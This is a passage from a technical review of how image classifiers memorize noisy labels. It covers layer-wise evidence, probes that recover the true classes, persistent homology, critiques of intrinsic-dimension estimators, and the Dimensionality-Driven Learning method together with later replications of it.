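Maini and colleagues tested directly whether memorization depends on the final layers. They reset those layers to their weights from earlier epochs and checked whether the network still predicted the wrong labels of its mislabeled training examples. They used two sizes of ResNet and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The resets had little effect on these predictions, even when the weights came from an epoch at which the network had memorized few of these labels.

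Maini and colleagues then took a ResNet trained with 10% label noise, reset one layer to its initial weights and retrained it on clean examples only, with the other layers frozen. For most layers, including the last few, the network again predicted nearly all the wrong labels, even though the layer had been retrained without them, so the information must have come from the frozen layers. They conclude that memorization depends on a small number of units scattered over many layers.

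Both results can be right, because the two experiments differ in noise rate, dataset and outcome. Earlier layers may preserve the details that identify a particular image, while late layers use those details to move the image to its assigned class. If so, memorization changes the geometry most in the late layers, but the network could not memorize with those layers alone.

How layers change during memorization also depends on the architecture. In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) compared each layer's representations across epochs. In a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the layers changed in step with one another as the network moved from general learning to memorization, which did not happen in ResNet-18. They measured similarity rather than dimension, but their result is a reason not to assume that a transformer's early layers stay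 unchanged.

### What remains of the true classes

Even when the representations of different classes are tangled together, they can still contain information about the true classes. Ketha and Ramaswamy looked for this information with a probe, a simple classifier applied to the representations in one layer. For each class, the probe fits a flat subspace to the training examples with that label, including the mislabeled ones. It then assigns a test image to the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with the image's representation. The probe uses only the noisy labels that the network was trained on.

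The table gives test accuracy for the network and for the probe on its best layer. The noise rates are nominal, because a randomly assigned label could be the true one.

| Network and data | Network, 40% noise | Probe, 40% noise | Network, 80% noise | Probe, 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 73.3% | 96.5% | 32.1% | 83.4% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 61.4% | 81.9% | 25.6% | 73.9% |
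| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 20.5% | 31.4% | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51.5% | 62.0% | 20.0% | 43.9% |

The gaps are large, but training did not create all of this information. Ketha and Ramaswamy also ran the probe on networks with random weights, and except at low noise, it still beat the trained network's own predictions. The probe usually did even better on a trained network, but not on MNIST at 80% noise, which has one of the largest gaps in the table. They also picked the best layer by its test accuracy, which slightly favours the probe.

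*On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026) tracked the probe's accuracy through training. In most networks, it rose with the network's own accuracy until the early peak. Both then fell, but on the best layers the probe's accuracy fell less and levelled off higher. The accuracy of a standard probe, trained to predict the noisy labels, often declined along with the network's. The result therefore depends on the choice of probe as well as on what the representation contains.

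The same paper also tested replacing the weights of the final classification step with one direction per class, taken from the second-to-last layer's representations of the noisy training set. In most of the networks, this raised test accuracy during the later part of training without any further training, so the second-to-last layer still separated the true classes better than the predictions suggested. The exception was ResNet-18, where probes on the later layers did no better than the network itself. Its best probe results came from early layers, where accuracy changed little during training.

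### How fitted noise spreads collapsed clouds

If training continues after a network has fitted its data, the representations of each class often shrink toward a single point and the class centres move as far apart as possible. Researchers call this neural collapse. It occurs on training data even when all the labels are random, so tight clustering of the training representations is not evidence that the network has learned a real pattern.

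Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization-Dilation*, therefore looked at test images. They defined dilation as the spread within the test classes relative to the spread between their centres. They measured memorization as the total distance between the corrupted training examples and the centres of their true classes, which they took from test images. They trained fully connected networks on pairs of classes from four image datasets, with noise rates from 2.5% to 40%. When memorization was low to moderate, the square root of dilation rose roughly linearly with it.

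Their explanation adds a reason, missing from the 2018 account, why wrong training labels should affect test images. No general feature distinguishes two training images of foxes that have different random labels, so the network has to exaggerate small differences between them to send them to distant places. Test images of foxes have similar small differences, so they spread out too.

Nguyen and colleagues turn this into a model with two classes. Let η be the noise rate, d the distance between the class centres, r the spread of each class, and m the distance that the network moves the corrupted examples from their true centre. The model requires that

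η·m ≤ C·r / d

where C is a constant. To move the corrupted examples all the way to the other centre, so that m equals d, the network needs a spread of at least η·d²/C. Twice the noise then requires twice the spread. Training has to balance the gain from fitting the wrong labels against the harm that the spread does to the clean examples.

They use the model to study label smoothing, which replaces a target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one, such as 0.95. They prove that, when noise is low, label smoothing reduces spread relative to the distance between classes. In the experiments, networks trained with label smoothing memorized less, but they showed the same dilation as ordinarily trained networks that had memorized the same amount. The proof assumes the link between memorization and spread, and the model leaves out memorization of clean examples.

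Spread also differs from dimension, since LID and TwoNN do not depend on a cloud's overall size. The second-to-last layer in the main experiments had only two units, so its dimension could hardly rise. Dilation can still raise a LID estimate from small batches, because neighbours from other classes become relatively closer as the clouds widen.

### Dimension and network width

Stephenson and colleagues also varied the width of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with 10% label noise. As the network got wider, its final test accuracy rose, fell and then rose again, a pattern called double descent because test error falls twice. The dimension of the test clouds at the final epoch moved with test error, falling, rising and then falling again. The radius and the correlation between class centres did not reverse in this way.

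Stephenson and colleagues suggest that width has two competing effects. In a layer with more units, each cloud can spread into more dimensions, but there is also more space between the clouds, so they need not crowd against the separating planes. They do not test this explanation and leave the mechanism for future work.

The widest networks have enough capacity to fit all the wrong labels, yet their test clouds had a lower intrinsic dimension than those of medium-sized networks. A lower dimension is therefore not evidence that one network has memorized fewer labels than another.

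## Clean and corrupted examples compared inside one network

The CIFAR-100 comparison of the best and final epochs left out the epochs in between, when a network has only begun to memorize. Sun and colleagues used persistent homology, which records loops in a cloud of points, to measure clean and corrupted examples separately at epochs 10, 25 and 50 of the same training runs. By epoch 50 the two groups had different shapes in the second-to-last layer, although the networks still predicted the true class for most of the corrupted examples. Persistent homology does not measure dimension, and only some of the results carry over to LID.

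### Loops that appear and fill in

The construction starts with a cloud of points and a distance threshold that grows from zero. An edge joins two points once the threshold reaches the distance between them, and a triangle is filled in once all three of its edges are present. As the threshold grows, some of the edges form loops with an empty middle. Each loop disappears when later edges cross its middle and triangles fill it.

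The simplest case is four points at the corners of a square with side 1. At a threshold of 1, the four sides appear and form a loop. At 1.41, the diagonals appear and triangles fill the square, so the loop has a lifetime of 0.41. Total persistence is the sum of the lifetimes of all the loops in a cloud. Sun and colleagues usually leave out loops that last less than 1% as long as the longest one. Scattered points form many short-lived loops by chance, so a high total does not mean that the data lie on a ring.

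If the square's sides double in length, the lifetime doubles to 0.83. Unlike LID, total persistence would therefore rise in a network that merely produced larger activations.

### The fixed probe

Sun and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at two noise settings, with eight random starts for each. They selected 25% or 50% of the training images and drew new labels for them from all ten classes, including the original one. As a result, only about 22.5% or 45% of the training labels changed, and only these count as corrupted.

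The probe was a fixed set of 4,000 training images, 400 from each true class, passed through every network at each checkpoint. Sun and colleagues computed persistence on 300 points from the clean group and 300 from the corrupted group. The two samples have to be the same size because more points produce more loops.

At epoch 10 they detected no difference between the groups. At epoch 25 only the number of loops differed, and only at the lower noise setting. At epoch 50 the corrupted group was higher on every statistic. The table divides the median for the corrupted groups by the median for the clean ones:

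| Statistic at epoch 50 | Depends on overall scale? | 25% setting | 50% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total persistence | Yes | 1.29 | 1.37 |
| Total persistence / largest distance in the cloud | No | 1.44 | 1.46 |
| Total persistence / total lifetime of separate pieces | No | 1.23 | 1.28 |
| Number of loops | No | 1.24 | 1.36 |

The "separate pieces" are the clumps into which a cloud falls at a small threshold, and each one lasts until an edge joins it to another. The corrupted group was higher in all eight networks, except in one network on the second statistic at the 25% setting. Three of the four statistics do not depend on overall scale, so larger activations cannot fully explain the difference. The corrupted examples differ in shape, which LID could in principle detect, but persistence cannot show whether their LID is higher.

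### Few wrong labels learned by epoch 50

At epoch 50, the networks predicted the assigned wrong label for 7% to 11% of the corrupted probe examples and the original label for 71% to 79%. They predicted a third class for the remaining 10% to 22%. If those errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes, only 1% to 3% of the corrupted examples would get their assigned label by chance. The networks had therefore probably begun to memorize the wrong labels, but had memorized few of them.

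One reading is that representations move before predictions change. The representation of a cat image mislabeled as a ship can move much of the way toward those of the ships before the network scores "ship" above "cat". The image doesn't count toward the memorized fraction until then, but the shape of the cloud of representations changes throughout. This would be a partial stage of the migration that Ma and colleagues described.

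A second experiment fits this reading. Sun and colleagues used a network trained on clean labels to find pairs of classes whose centres lay either close together or far apart, then gave those pairs conflicting labels. At epoch 50, total persistence was 1.445 times as large for the distant pairs as for the close ones, and it was larger in all ten random starts. Examples that have to move farther would stretch the cloud more. But this was raw persistence, so larger activations may account for some of the difference.

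The difference could also come from a minority of the corrupted points. About 60 to 90 of the 300 already had a prediction other than their original label. If these lay far from the rest, they might raise the total on their own, even if the other 210 or more looked just like clean examples. Removing them and recomputing persistence would settle this, but Sun and colleagues do not report such a test.

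Alternatively, the clean examples may have moved. Training draws each clean example toward others of its class, but a corrupted example's label does not pull it toward its true class. The clean group could then tighten while the corrupted group stayed about where unseen images of the same classes would be. In that case, the gap would reflect how well the network fits its correct labels. Comparing both groups with test images would be a natural way to check this. Sun and colleagues found no detectable difference between test images and the probe as a whole, but they did not compare test images with the clean and corrupted groups separately.

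Examining the loops does not help us choose between these readings. In a toy problem with two round clouds of points in the plane and some flipped labels near the boundary, persistence rose with the share of flipped labels. But the longest-lived loops contained no detectable excess of flipped points across 20 random starts, so we can't interpret each loop as a detour around a mislabeled example.

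Epoch 50 was also the last checkpoint for the probe, so the experiment does not show whether the difference keeps growing once the network has learned most of the wrong labels, or reverses, as the dimension of the memorized class clouds did in the late layers on CIFAR-100. The difference was absent at epoch 10 and barely visible at epoch 25, so it gives little early warning.

### Gaussian clouds with the same spread

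To test whether the corrupted group had any unusual structure, Sun and colleagues compared it with artificial data. For every true class in a group, they drew points from a Gaussian distribution with the same centre and covariance, which describes how far the class spreads in each direction. They then subtracted the persistence of the artificial points from that of the real ones. The excess did not differ detectably between the clean and corrupted groups.

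Judging from eight networks per setting, the positions and spreads of the class clouds are thus enough to explain the difference. This weakens the case for persistent homology in particular, since a covariance matrix is much simpler to compute than a list of loops.

It is less of a problem for dimension. A Gaussian cloud that spreads evenly over more directions has a higher dimension, and the control would reproduce that. But the control would also reproduce a class that had only become wider relative to the gaps between classes. The same ambiguity affects LID in batches of 128, where neighbours from other classes enter the estimate.

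### Activation norm and the missing crossover

Sun and colleagues also tested how well a single measurement at epoch 10 indicates a network's noise rate, by fitting a straight line in each of five combinations of network and dataset. The mean length of the activation vectors, or activation norm, explained an average of 93.6% of the variation in noise rate, compared with 90.8% for total persistence. When networks trained on fully random labels were excluded, the figures were 89.2% and 72.9%. The lines were evaluated on the same runs they were fitted to, so these figures don't show how well either measurement would predict the noise rate in new runs.

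Rescaling every vector to length one reduced the average for persistence from 0.908 to 0.606, so much of the early signal came from the size of the activations. LID cannot use this information about noise, which a plain average of vector lengths would provide without any search for neighbours.

Rescaling leaves LID unchanged only when every example is scaled by the same factor. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, tested unequal scaling by drawing points from a 70-dimensional Gaussian and multiplying each by its own random factor. Points with small factors then appear more often as neighbours. The estimate from a method that combines distances with angles fell from 71.9 to 22.8, but the distance part alone still gave 71.2. LID uses only distances, so moderate differences in norm may affect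 it little, although the distance estimate in this test included a small-sample correction that the LID formula lacks.

Sun and colleagues used test images to look for a crossover during training, the checkpoint after which networks trained on noisy labels stay above matching networks trained on clean ones. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the 50% setting, the noisy networks started lower and crossed at epoch 30, or at epoch 20 when the activations were normalized in any of four ways. ResNet-18 showed no crossover on CIFAR-100, with or without normalization. With vectors of length one, persistence on CIFAR-100 fell by 16% between epochs 10 and 50 under clean labels and by 57% under noisy ones. ResNet-34, a deeper network of the same family, showed no crossover even on CIFAR-10.

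This does not contradict the rise in LID that Ma and colleagues mention for CIFAR-100, because a turning point is the lowest point on a noisy network's own curve, while a crossover depends on a second network trained with clean labels. The CIFAR-100 curves also mostly describe how the classes lie relative to one another, since there are only about three points per class. Still, the effect disappears between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on the same images, which is a reason to check the LID curve on each new architecture before relying on it.

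### Local PCA dimension

The result closest to LID comes from local principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Local PCA applies this to a small neighbourhood, here ten neighbours, and estimates how many directions contribute to the variation. If the estimate depends on each direction's share of the variance, as it usually does, the overall scale of the points doesn't affect it.

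On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, local PCA dimension had a rank correlation of 0.946 with the noise level at both epoch 25 and epoch 50. The comparison covered five networks at each of three noise levels, including clean labels but not fully random ones. Networks at the same noise level tie in rank, which limits the correlation to about 0.945 unless some of the dimensions also tie. The reported value therefore suggests a practically perfect ordering, with local dimension rising with the noise level.

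This supports the 2018 finding with a method that does not use the LID formula, but it compares whole networks. Sun and colleagues do not report local PCA dimension separately for clean and corrupted examples, so the figure of 0.946 cannot show that the corrupted examples are responsible.

They also have some evidence on pair-flip (class-pair) noise, which the 2018 experiments did not cover. In ResNet-18, random relabeling gave a higher local PCA dimension than class-pair relabeling in all 24 comparisons at epoch 50. But random relabeling had changed about 1.8 times as many labels, so the comparison does not separate the kind of noise from its amount. It would have been fairer to compare the highest class-pair setting, which changed 20% of labels, with the middle random setting, which changed about 18%.

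In a vision transformer, the imbalance was reversed. Noise with random destinations changed about 13% and 27% of the labels, while noise with one fixed destination per class changed 20% and 40%. Total persistence at epoch 50 was still 18% and 48% higher with random destinations, as expected if examples with the same wrong label become one another's neighbours. However, these totals depend on scale, and they were computed on images grouped by assigned label. A group with mislabeled images from nine classes is more varied to begin with than one with mislabeled images from a single class.

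### Do the estimators measure dimension?

Schulte and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator used to compute the LID curves do not track the true dimension of a network's representations.

Part of the argument concerns bias in the estimators. On 5,000 points drawn evenly from balls of known dimension, both estimates were too low, and the error grew with the dimension. Researchers have long known about this bias, and usually respond that the estimates are lower bounds whose rises and falls are still meaningful. Schulte and Rügamer challenge that response with their theorem.

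The theorem uses the limit definition of dimension at a point. If the share of the data within distance r of the point is μ(r), the dimension is the limit of ln μ(r) / ln r as r goes to zero. When μ(r) grows as r^D, the limit is D. Now suppose that a layer never stretches a distance by more than some factor L. Mathematicians call such a map Lipschitz, and nearly all standard layers qualify. Every point within r/L of the original point lands within r of its image, so the share of data near the image is at least (r/L)^D, up to a constant that vanishes in the limit. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln r, which is negative for small r, gives

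ln μ(r) / ln r ≤ D − D · ln L / ln r

As r shrinks, the last term goes to zero and the bound becomes D, so the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. A layer can fold a sheet, stretch it or flatten it to a line, but cannot turn it into a solid. Standard self-attention, which combines information across positions in a transformer, satisfies the condition only when its inputs are bounded.

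Many studies find that estimated intrinsic dimension rises through the early layers and falls in the later ones, and Schulte and Rügamer find the rise even within single ImageNet classes. If the true dimension cannot increase but the estimate does, the error varies between layers, so comparing estimates between layers does not remove it.

The estimates instead follow the spacing of neighbours. In three language models, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts through the early layers. If distances of 1 and 2 both grow by 3, they become 4 and 5, and their ratio drops from 2 to 1.25. If those were the median ratios, the TwoNN estimate would rise from 1 dimension to 3.1. The estimates also rose and fell with an entropy that increases as variance spreads more evenly over many straight directions.

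The proof applies in the limit as distances shrink to zero, which no dataset reaches. At the distances between actual neighbours, the term with L can be large, and the bound then rules out very little. A sheet of paper crumpled into a ball is two-dimensional in that limit, but a point inside the ball has neighbours in all three dimensions unless one looks at distances smaller than the folds. An estimate of three would correctly describe the neighbourhood, though not the paper itself. Schulte and Rügamer show that the true dimension of a language model's representations is always zero, because the set of possible prompts is countable. Any positive estimate must therefore describe something at a larger scale.

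From the start, Ma and colleagues claimed only that the dimension of the underlying surface influences LID, not that the two are equal. Even so, the estimator does not justify their description of subspaces that compress and expand. A disc squeezed to a thousandth of its width is still two-dimensional, but its estimated dimension may fall to nearly one.

### How far a comparison within one run helps

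*Less is More* (2025), a study of local dimension in language models during training, replied to the objection before the objection was published. The study uses a local form of TwoNN and acknowledges that this estimator is accurate only under strong assumptions about how the points are distributed. The estimates also vary with the size of the sample and of the neighbourhood. The study argues that changes matter more than absolute values, so each estimate should be compared with the starting value of the same run.

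The theorem orders the layers of one finished network and does not apply to comparisons of one layer at two epochs. A layer might flatten the data to a line at epoch 10 and to a sheet at epoch 50, so that the true dimension rises from one to two while staying within the limit set by the input. Keeping the layer, the images and the number of neighbours fixed also removes the most obvious reasons for two estimates to differ.

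The bias in high dimensions is not a serious problem either. An estimator that increasingly underestimates the dimension as it grows will make a rise look smaller, but it won't create one as long as its estimates still increase with the true dimension.

The reply is weaker against the finding about neighbour spacing. The other errors may not stay constant while the weights change, because training alters what the estimates respond to, such as the gaps between classes and the evenness of the spread within them. An estimate can therefore turn upward during a run while the true dimension stays the same. This may be acceptable for someone who only wants a warning of memorization, provided that experiments with known wrong labels show the warning coming at the right time. But a rising estimate would not be adequate evidence that each mislabeled example adds a dimension to its surroundings.

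Huang and colleagues ran three dimension estimators on four trained image networks, and all three showed the same rise and fall from layer to layer. This agreement offers only limited reassurance, because all three rely on neighbour distances and could share the same error. The values were also far less stable than the shape of the curve. At the layer where the curve peaked, one calibration method gave dimensions of 17 to 37, depending on the network, and another gave 115 to 248. A rule such as "stop when the dimension passes 20" would therefore be meaningless outside the setup it was tuned on, while a rule based on the direction of change would at least not depend on the scale of the estimates.

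## Dimensionality-driven learning: changing the labels at the turning point

A rise in LID can be a useful warning even if its cause is unclear. Ma and colleagues used it to build a training method called Dimensionality-Driven Learning (D2L). The network trains normally until LID starts to rise. After that, D2L replaces each label with a mix of the given label and the network's own prediction, so that the network can keep learning from clean examples while wrong labels influence it less.

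### Detecting the turn

After every epoch, D2L computes the network's average LID from random batches of training examples, which takes only 1–2% of the training time. The algorithm compares the new average with the averages from the preceding w epochs, and flags a turn if

LID now − mean of the last w values > 2 × standard deviation of those values

It then restores the network to its state one epoch earlier, because Ma and colleagues regard the flagged epoch as the first with overfitting. It does this at most once per run.

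The rule's sensitivity depends on how much LID has varied within the window. The experimental settings don't include a value for w, so this example uses a window of five epochs. If the last five averages are 6.4, 6.2, 6.1, 6.0 and 6.0, their mean is 6.14 and their standard deviation is 0.15, so LID must exceed 6.44 to trigger the rule. If they are 6.02, 5.98, 6.01, 5.99 and 6.00, it only has to exceed 6.03. A small random fluctuation could therefore trigger the rule when the curve is flat.

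A longer window can miss a slow rise. If LID rises by the same step every epoch throughout a ten-epoch window, the next value is 5.5 steps above the window's mean. This is below the threshold of two standard deviations, or 5.7 steps, so D2L flags nothing. If the flag comes late for a reason like this, going back one epoch will not undo memorization from earlier epochs.

### Mixing labels with predictions

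After the turn, D2L trains each example on the target

y* = α·y + (1 − α)·ŷ

Here y is the given label and ŷ is the class the network currently predicts, both as vectors with a 1 for one class and 0 for the rest. If α is 0.6 and the network still predicts "cat" for a cat image mislabeled "ship", the target is 0.6 ship and 0.4 cat. If the prediction matches the given label, the target is that label.

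With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the push on each class score equals the target minus the predicted probability. If the given label is "ship" but the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "ship" 0.1, training on the given label alone pushes the ship score up with a strength of 0.9. The push falls to 0.5 when α is 0.6 and to 0.27 when α is 0.37.

The network can still memorize the wrong label when the target gives that label less weight. While α is above one half, the network can match the target only by making "ship" the more probable class. Once it does, ŷ changes to "ship" and the target becomes entirely "ship". The network can match the target and still predict "cat" only if α is below one half.

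D2L uses the same α for every example. The calculation uses a single average LID for the whole network, so D2L does not use LID to tell corrupted examples from clean ones, which some later methods try to do. It treats examples differently only according to whether the network's prediction agrees with the label. If the network misclassifies a clean image, D2L discounts the correct label as much as it would a wrong one.

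### How much LID affects the weight

The weight on the given label at epoch i, out of T planned epochs, is

α = exp[ −(i/T) · (LID now / lowest earlier LID) ]

Before the turn, α is simply 1. The CIFAR-10 experiments ran for 120 epochs, which gives these values after the turn:

| Epoch | α if LID equals its earlier minimum | α if LID is 20% above it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 60 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
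| 90 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 120 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

A 20% rise in LID lowers α by 0.05 to 0.07, while going from epoch 40 to epoch 120 roughly halves it. Because α depends only on the product of i/T and the LID ratio, a 20% rise at epoch 60 lowers α as much as waiting until epoch 72. LID would have to double at epoch 60 to lower α to its value at the end of training.

LID probably has even less influence in practice. Ma and colleagues found that it stayed much lower under D2L than under the other methods they compared, so the ratio should remain fairly close to one after the turning point. In that case α is about exp(−i/T), which can be calculated before training starts, and LID mainly determines when α drops from 1 to this curve.

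If LID is at its minimum, α falls below one half at epoch 84, shortly after the second cut in the learning rate. D2L's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 had already levelled off by about epoch 60, when the given labels still had more than half the weight. The weaker push toward the given labels and the lower learning rate since epoch 40 may therefore have limited memorization more than any replacement of wrong labels by correct predictions.

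The schedule also depends on the planned length of training. At epoch 60, with LID at its minimum, α is 0.61 in a run of 120 epochs but 0.78 in a run of 240, even if the two networks are identical up to that point.

### Results on four datasets

Ma and colleagues tested D2L with symmetric noise on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They ran every setting five times, with new random starting weights and new wrong labels. All methods for a dataset used the same network and the same number of epochs. The table gives the mean test accuracy for D2L, ordinary training and two of its rivals:

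| Dataset | Noise rate | Ordinary training | Hard bootstrapping | Forward correction | D2L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| | 20% | 88.0% | 87.7% | 96.5% | 98.8% |
| | 40% | 68.5% | 69.5% | 94.9% | 98.5% |
| | 60% | 45.5% | 50.5% | 82.9% | 94.7% |
| SVHN | 0% | 90.1% | 89.5% | 90.2% | 90.3% |
| | 20% | 79.1% | 81.2% | 85.5% | 87.6% |
| | 40% | 62.9% | 63.3% | 79.1% | 82.7% |
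| | 60% | 38.5% | 47.6% | 62.6% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 89.3% | 89.1% | 90.3% | 89.4% |
| | 20% | 81.5% | 81.2% | 84.6% | 85.1% |
| | 40% | 73.5% | 76.7% | 82.8% | 83.4% |
| | 60% | 67.0% | 70.6% | 72.4% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 68.2% | 68.3% | 68.5% | 68.6% |
| | 20% | 52.9% | 58.5% | 60.3% | 62.2% |
| | 40% | 42.9% | 44.4% | 51.3% | 52.0% |
| | 60% | 30.1% | 36.7% | 41.2% | 42.3% |

D2L had the highest accuracy in every setting with wrong labels. Its gains were largest on MNIST and SVHN, where it kept most of its accuracy even at 60% noise. On CIFAR-10, it was only about half a percentage point more accurate than forward correction at each of the three noise rates, and almost a point less accurate when all the labels were correct.

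The near tie with forward correction still favours D2L, because forward correction needs mislabeling rates that a user would first have to estimate. D2L doesn't even need the overall noise rate.

Hard bootstrapping is the compared method most similar to D2L. It mixes labels with predictions at a constant weight from the start, while D2L begins mixing after a turning point and uses a falling weight. D2L was ahead by 6.7 points on CIFAR-10 at 40% noise and by 44 points on MNIST at 60% noise, so the timing or the strength of the mixing clearly matters. Because the methods differ in both, the comparison cannot show that the turning point found using LID was the right time to start mixing.

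Ma and colleagues also counted test images close to a class boundary, the measure Arpit and colleagues had introduced, and found fewer under D2L than under competing methods. In two-dimensional maps of the representations at 60% noise, ordinary training left many clean and mislabeled examples overlapping, while D2L separated the two classes and put the mislabeled images into small scattered groups. These groups presumably reflect the nine other classes the images came from.

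A network can have low LID because it has learned too little, so low LID is not always a sign of success. On CIFAR-10 with 60% label noise, backward correction, which multiplies the loss by a matrix describing the noise, ended with low LID but only 45.4% test accuracy, against 67.0% for ordinary training. Ma and colleagues attribute this to underfitting.

### Missing comparisons

The most important missing comparison is with plain early stopping. The other methods trained for the full number of epochs, so their networks had time to memorize the noisy labels, and some of D2L's advantage may come simply from acting before memorization set in. In Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST runs with 40% noise, the early peak in test accuracy was only about two points below D2L's result at that noise rate. The networks and optimizers differ, and picking the peak requires clean test labels, but well-timed early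 stopping could plausibly recover most of the accuracy that D2L recovers.

A second control would keep the weight exp(−i/T) and the mixing but begin at a fixed epoch, with no LID in the formula. If this worked as well as D2L, detecting the turning point would be unnecessary. If it worked only when the starting epoch was tuned for each dataset and noise rate, LID would be useful for avoiding that tuning. A random starting epoch would be a stricter test of the same thing. The published comparison includes neither version.

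The 2018 experiments also covered only symmetric noise, and Ma and colleagues leave open how asymmetric noise affects dimension. They justify testing only symmetric noise by citing evidence that it is harder than noise restricted to certain classes, although pair-flip noise was harder in the *Co-teaching* experiments on MNIST. They also did not test human labeling errors, which tend to occur between classes that look alike.

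### Later tests of D2L

Several papers in 2019 used D2L as a rival for their own methods, which provides new tests of it, if not always tests by outsiders. *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) came from a team that included Ma and Wang. *Meta-Weight-Net* (2019) and *Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels* (2019) came from other groups, and the latter followed the original setup and linked to the original code, but used a 44-layer ResNet throughout. The table gives test accuracy for D2L first and ordinary training second, under symmetric noise:

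| Experiment | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-10, 60% | CIFAR-100, 40% | CIFAR-100, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 83.4 / 73.5 | 72.8 / 67.0 | 52.0 / 42.9 | 42.3 / 30.1 |
| *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* | 76.8 / 78.7 | 60.7 / 66.6 | 52.0 / 50.8 | 35.3 / 25.4 |
| *Meta-Weight-Net* | 85.6 / 68.1 | 68.0 / 53.1 | 52.1 / 51.1 | 41.1 / 30.9 |
| *Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels* | 86.7 / 63.8 | 76.8 / 62.5 | 63.6 / 45.1 | 9.5 / 35.0 |

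The two outside groups confirmed a large benefit on CIFAR-10. Oddly, the worst CIFAR-10 results came from the team that included D2L's own authors. In that team's tests, D2L did worse than ordinary training at every noise rate. On MNIST, the same team found large gains, with 93.6% for D2L and 46.5% for ordinary training at 60% noise.

Regularization, meaning techniques that discourage overfitting, may explain part of the difference. Luo and colleagues say that LID tends to fall and then rise in poorly regularized networks. The symmetric cross-entropy experiments used a smaller network than the 2018 experiments and penalized large weights fifty times as strongly. Ordinary training lost less accuracy to the noise there, so D2L had less memorization to prevent.

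That cannot be the whole explanation, because with clean labels D2L scored 86.7% and ordinary training scored 89.3%. The two methods are identical until D2L detects a turning point. If nothing else differed between the runs, D2L must have detected one even though there were no wrong labels to memorize, and the mixing that followed lowered its score. Ansuini and colleagues had seen dimension rise on correctly labelled CIFAR-10, so such false alarms are unsurprising.

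With clean labels, D2L lost much more accuracy in *Meta-Weight-Net*, where a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 reached 66.2% with D2L and 80.0% with ordinary training. These runs lasted only 40 epochs and kept a high learning rate until epoch 36. With LID at its minimum, α falls below one half at epoch 28, so the network's predictions may have begun to outweigh the given labels while many of those predictions were still wrong. Hard bootstrapping, which also trains on the network's predictions, did just as badly at 64.5%, so the problem was probably training on predictions rather than using LID.

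#### Very high noise and collapse

*Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) compared D2L with other methods on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-32 and five runs per setting. D2L reached 86.1% accuracy under 20% symmetric noise and 67.4% under 50%, while Co-teaching reached 89.1% and 82.1%. D2L's standard deviation at 50% noise was 13.6 points, so at least one run must have performed very poorly. Its test accuracy also declined late in training in all four noise settings, although D2L was designed to prevent that decline.

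At 80% noise, D2L's accuracy was 10.02%, with a standard deviation of only 0.04 points. A network that gives all 10,000 test images the same class scores exactly 10%, whereas random guesses would vary by about 0.3 points from run to run. The networks had therefore probably collapsed to predicting a single class. D2L can keep a network in this state because, once α is below one half, a network that predicts "frog" for every image trains mostly on the target "frog", so training does little to change its predictions.

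Bootstrapping appears to have the same weakness. In *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 80% noise was 1.00% (standard deviation 0.01 points), which is chance level for 100 classes. Ordinary training reached 5.3%.

D2L reached only 9.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 60% noise. *Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels* replaced the network's final classification step with Gaussian distributions fitted to each class's representations in several layers, ignoring the outliers in each class. This raised accuracy to 40.6% without retraining the network, so the layers below the output still held a good deal of information about the true classes.

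#### Asymmetric and realistic label errors

The later experiments also supplied the missing results on asymmetric noise. With ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 and 40% of labels flipped to similar classes, *Meta-Weight-Net* reported 83.9% for D2L and 70.8% for ordinary training. *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* reported 85.6% for D2L and 84.6% for Co-teaching under 40% asymmetric noise. But in the symmetric cross-entropy experiments, D2L again did worse than ordinary training, with 73.3% against 78.5%.

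These accuracies don't show whether asymmetric noise raises LID as symmetric noise does. D2L starts mixing after any flag, whatever caused LID to rise, and mixing can help whenever the network's predictions are better than the given labels.

D2L failed on a more realistic type of error. *Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels* trained weak classifiers on a small part of each dataset and let them label the rest. Between 32% and 38% of the resulting labels were wrong, often because the classifier had confused similar classes such as cats and dogs. A new network then learned from these labels, with the following test accuracies:

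| Dataset and source of the labels | Ordinary training | D2L |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 67.2% | 66.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 62.3% | 59.1% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 68.8% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 50.7% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 50.7% | 23.7% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG | 51.1% | 41.0% |

Hard bootstrapping and forward correction stayed within about 0.6 points of ordinary training in all six cases, so they neither helped nor hurt much. This is probably because another network can learn a classifier's mistakes as a pattern. If dark cats usually carry the label "dog", fitting those labels takes little memorization in the sense used here. The network will also tend to predict "dog" for dark cats, so mixing its predictions into the labels cannot correct them.

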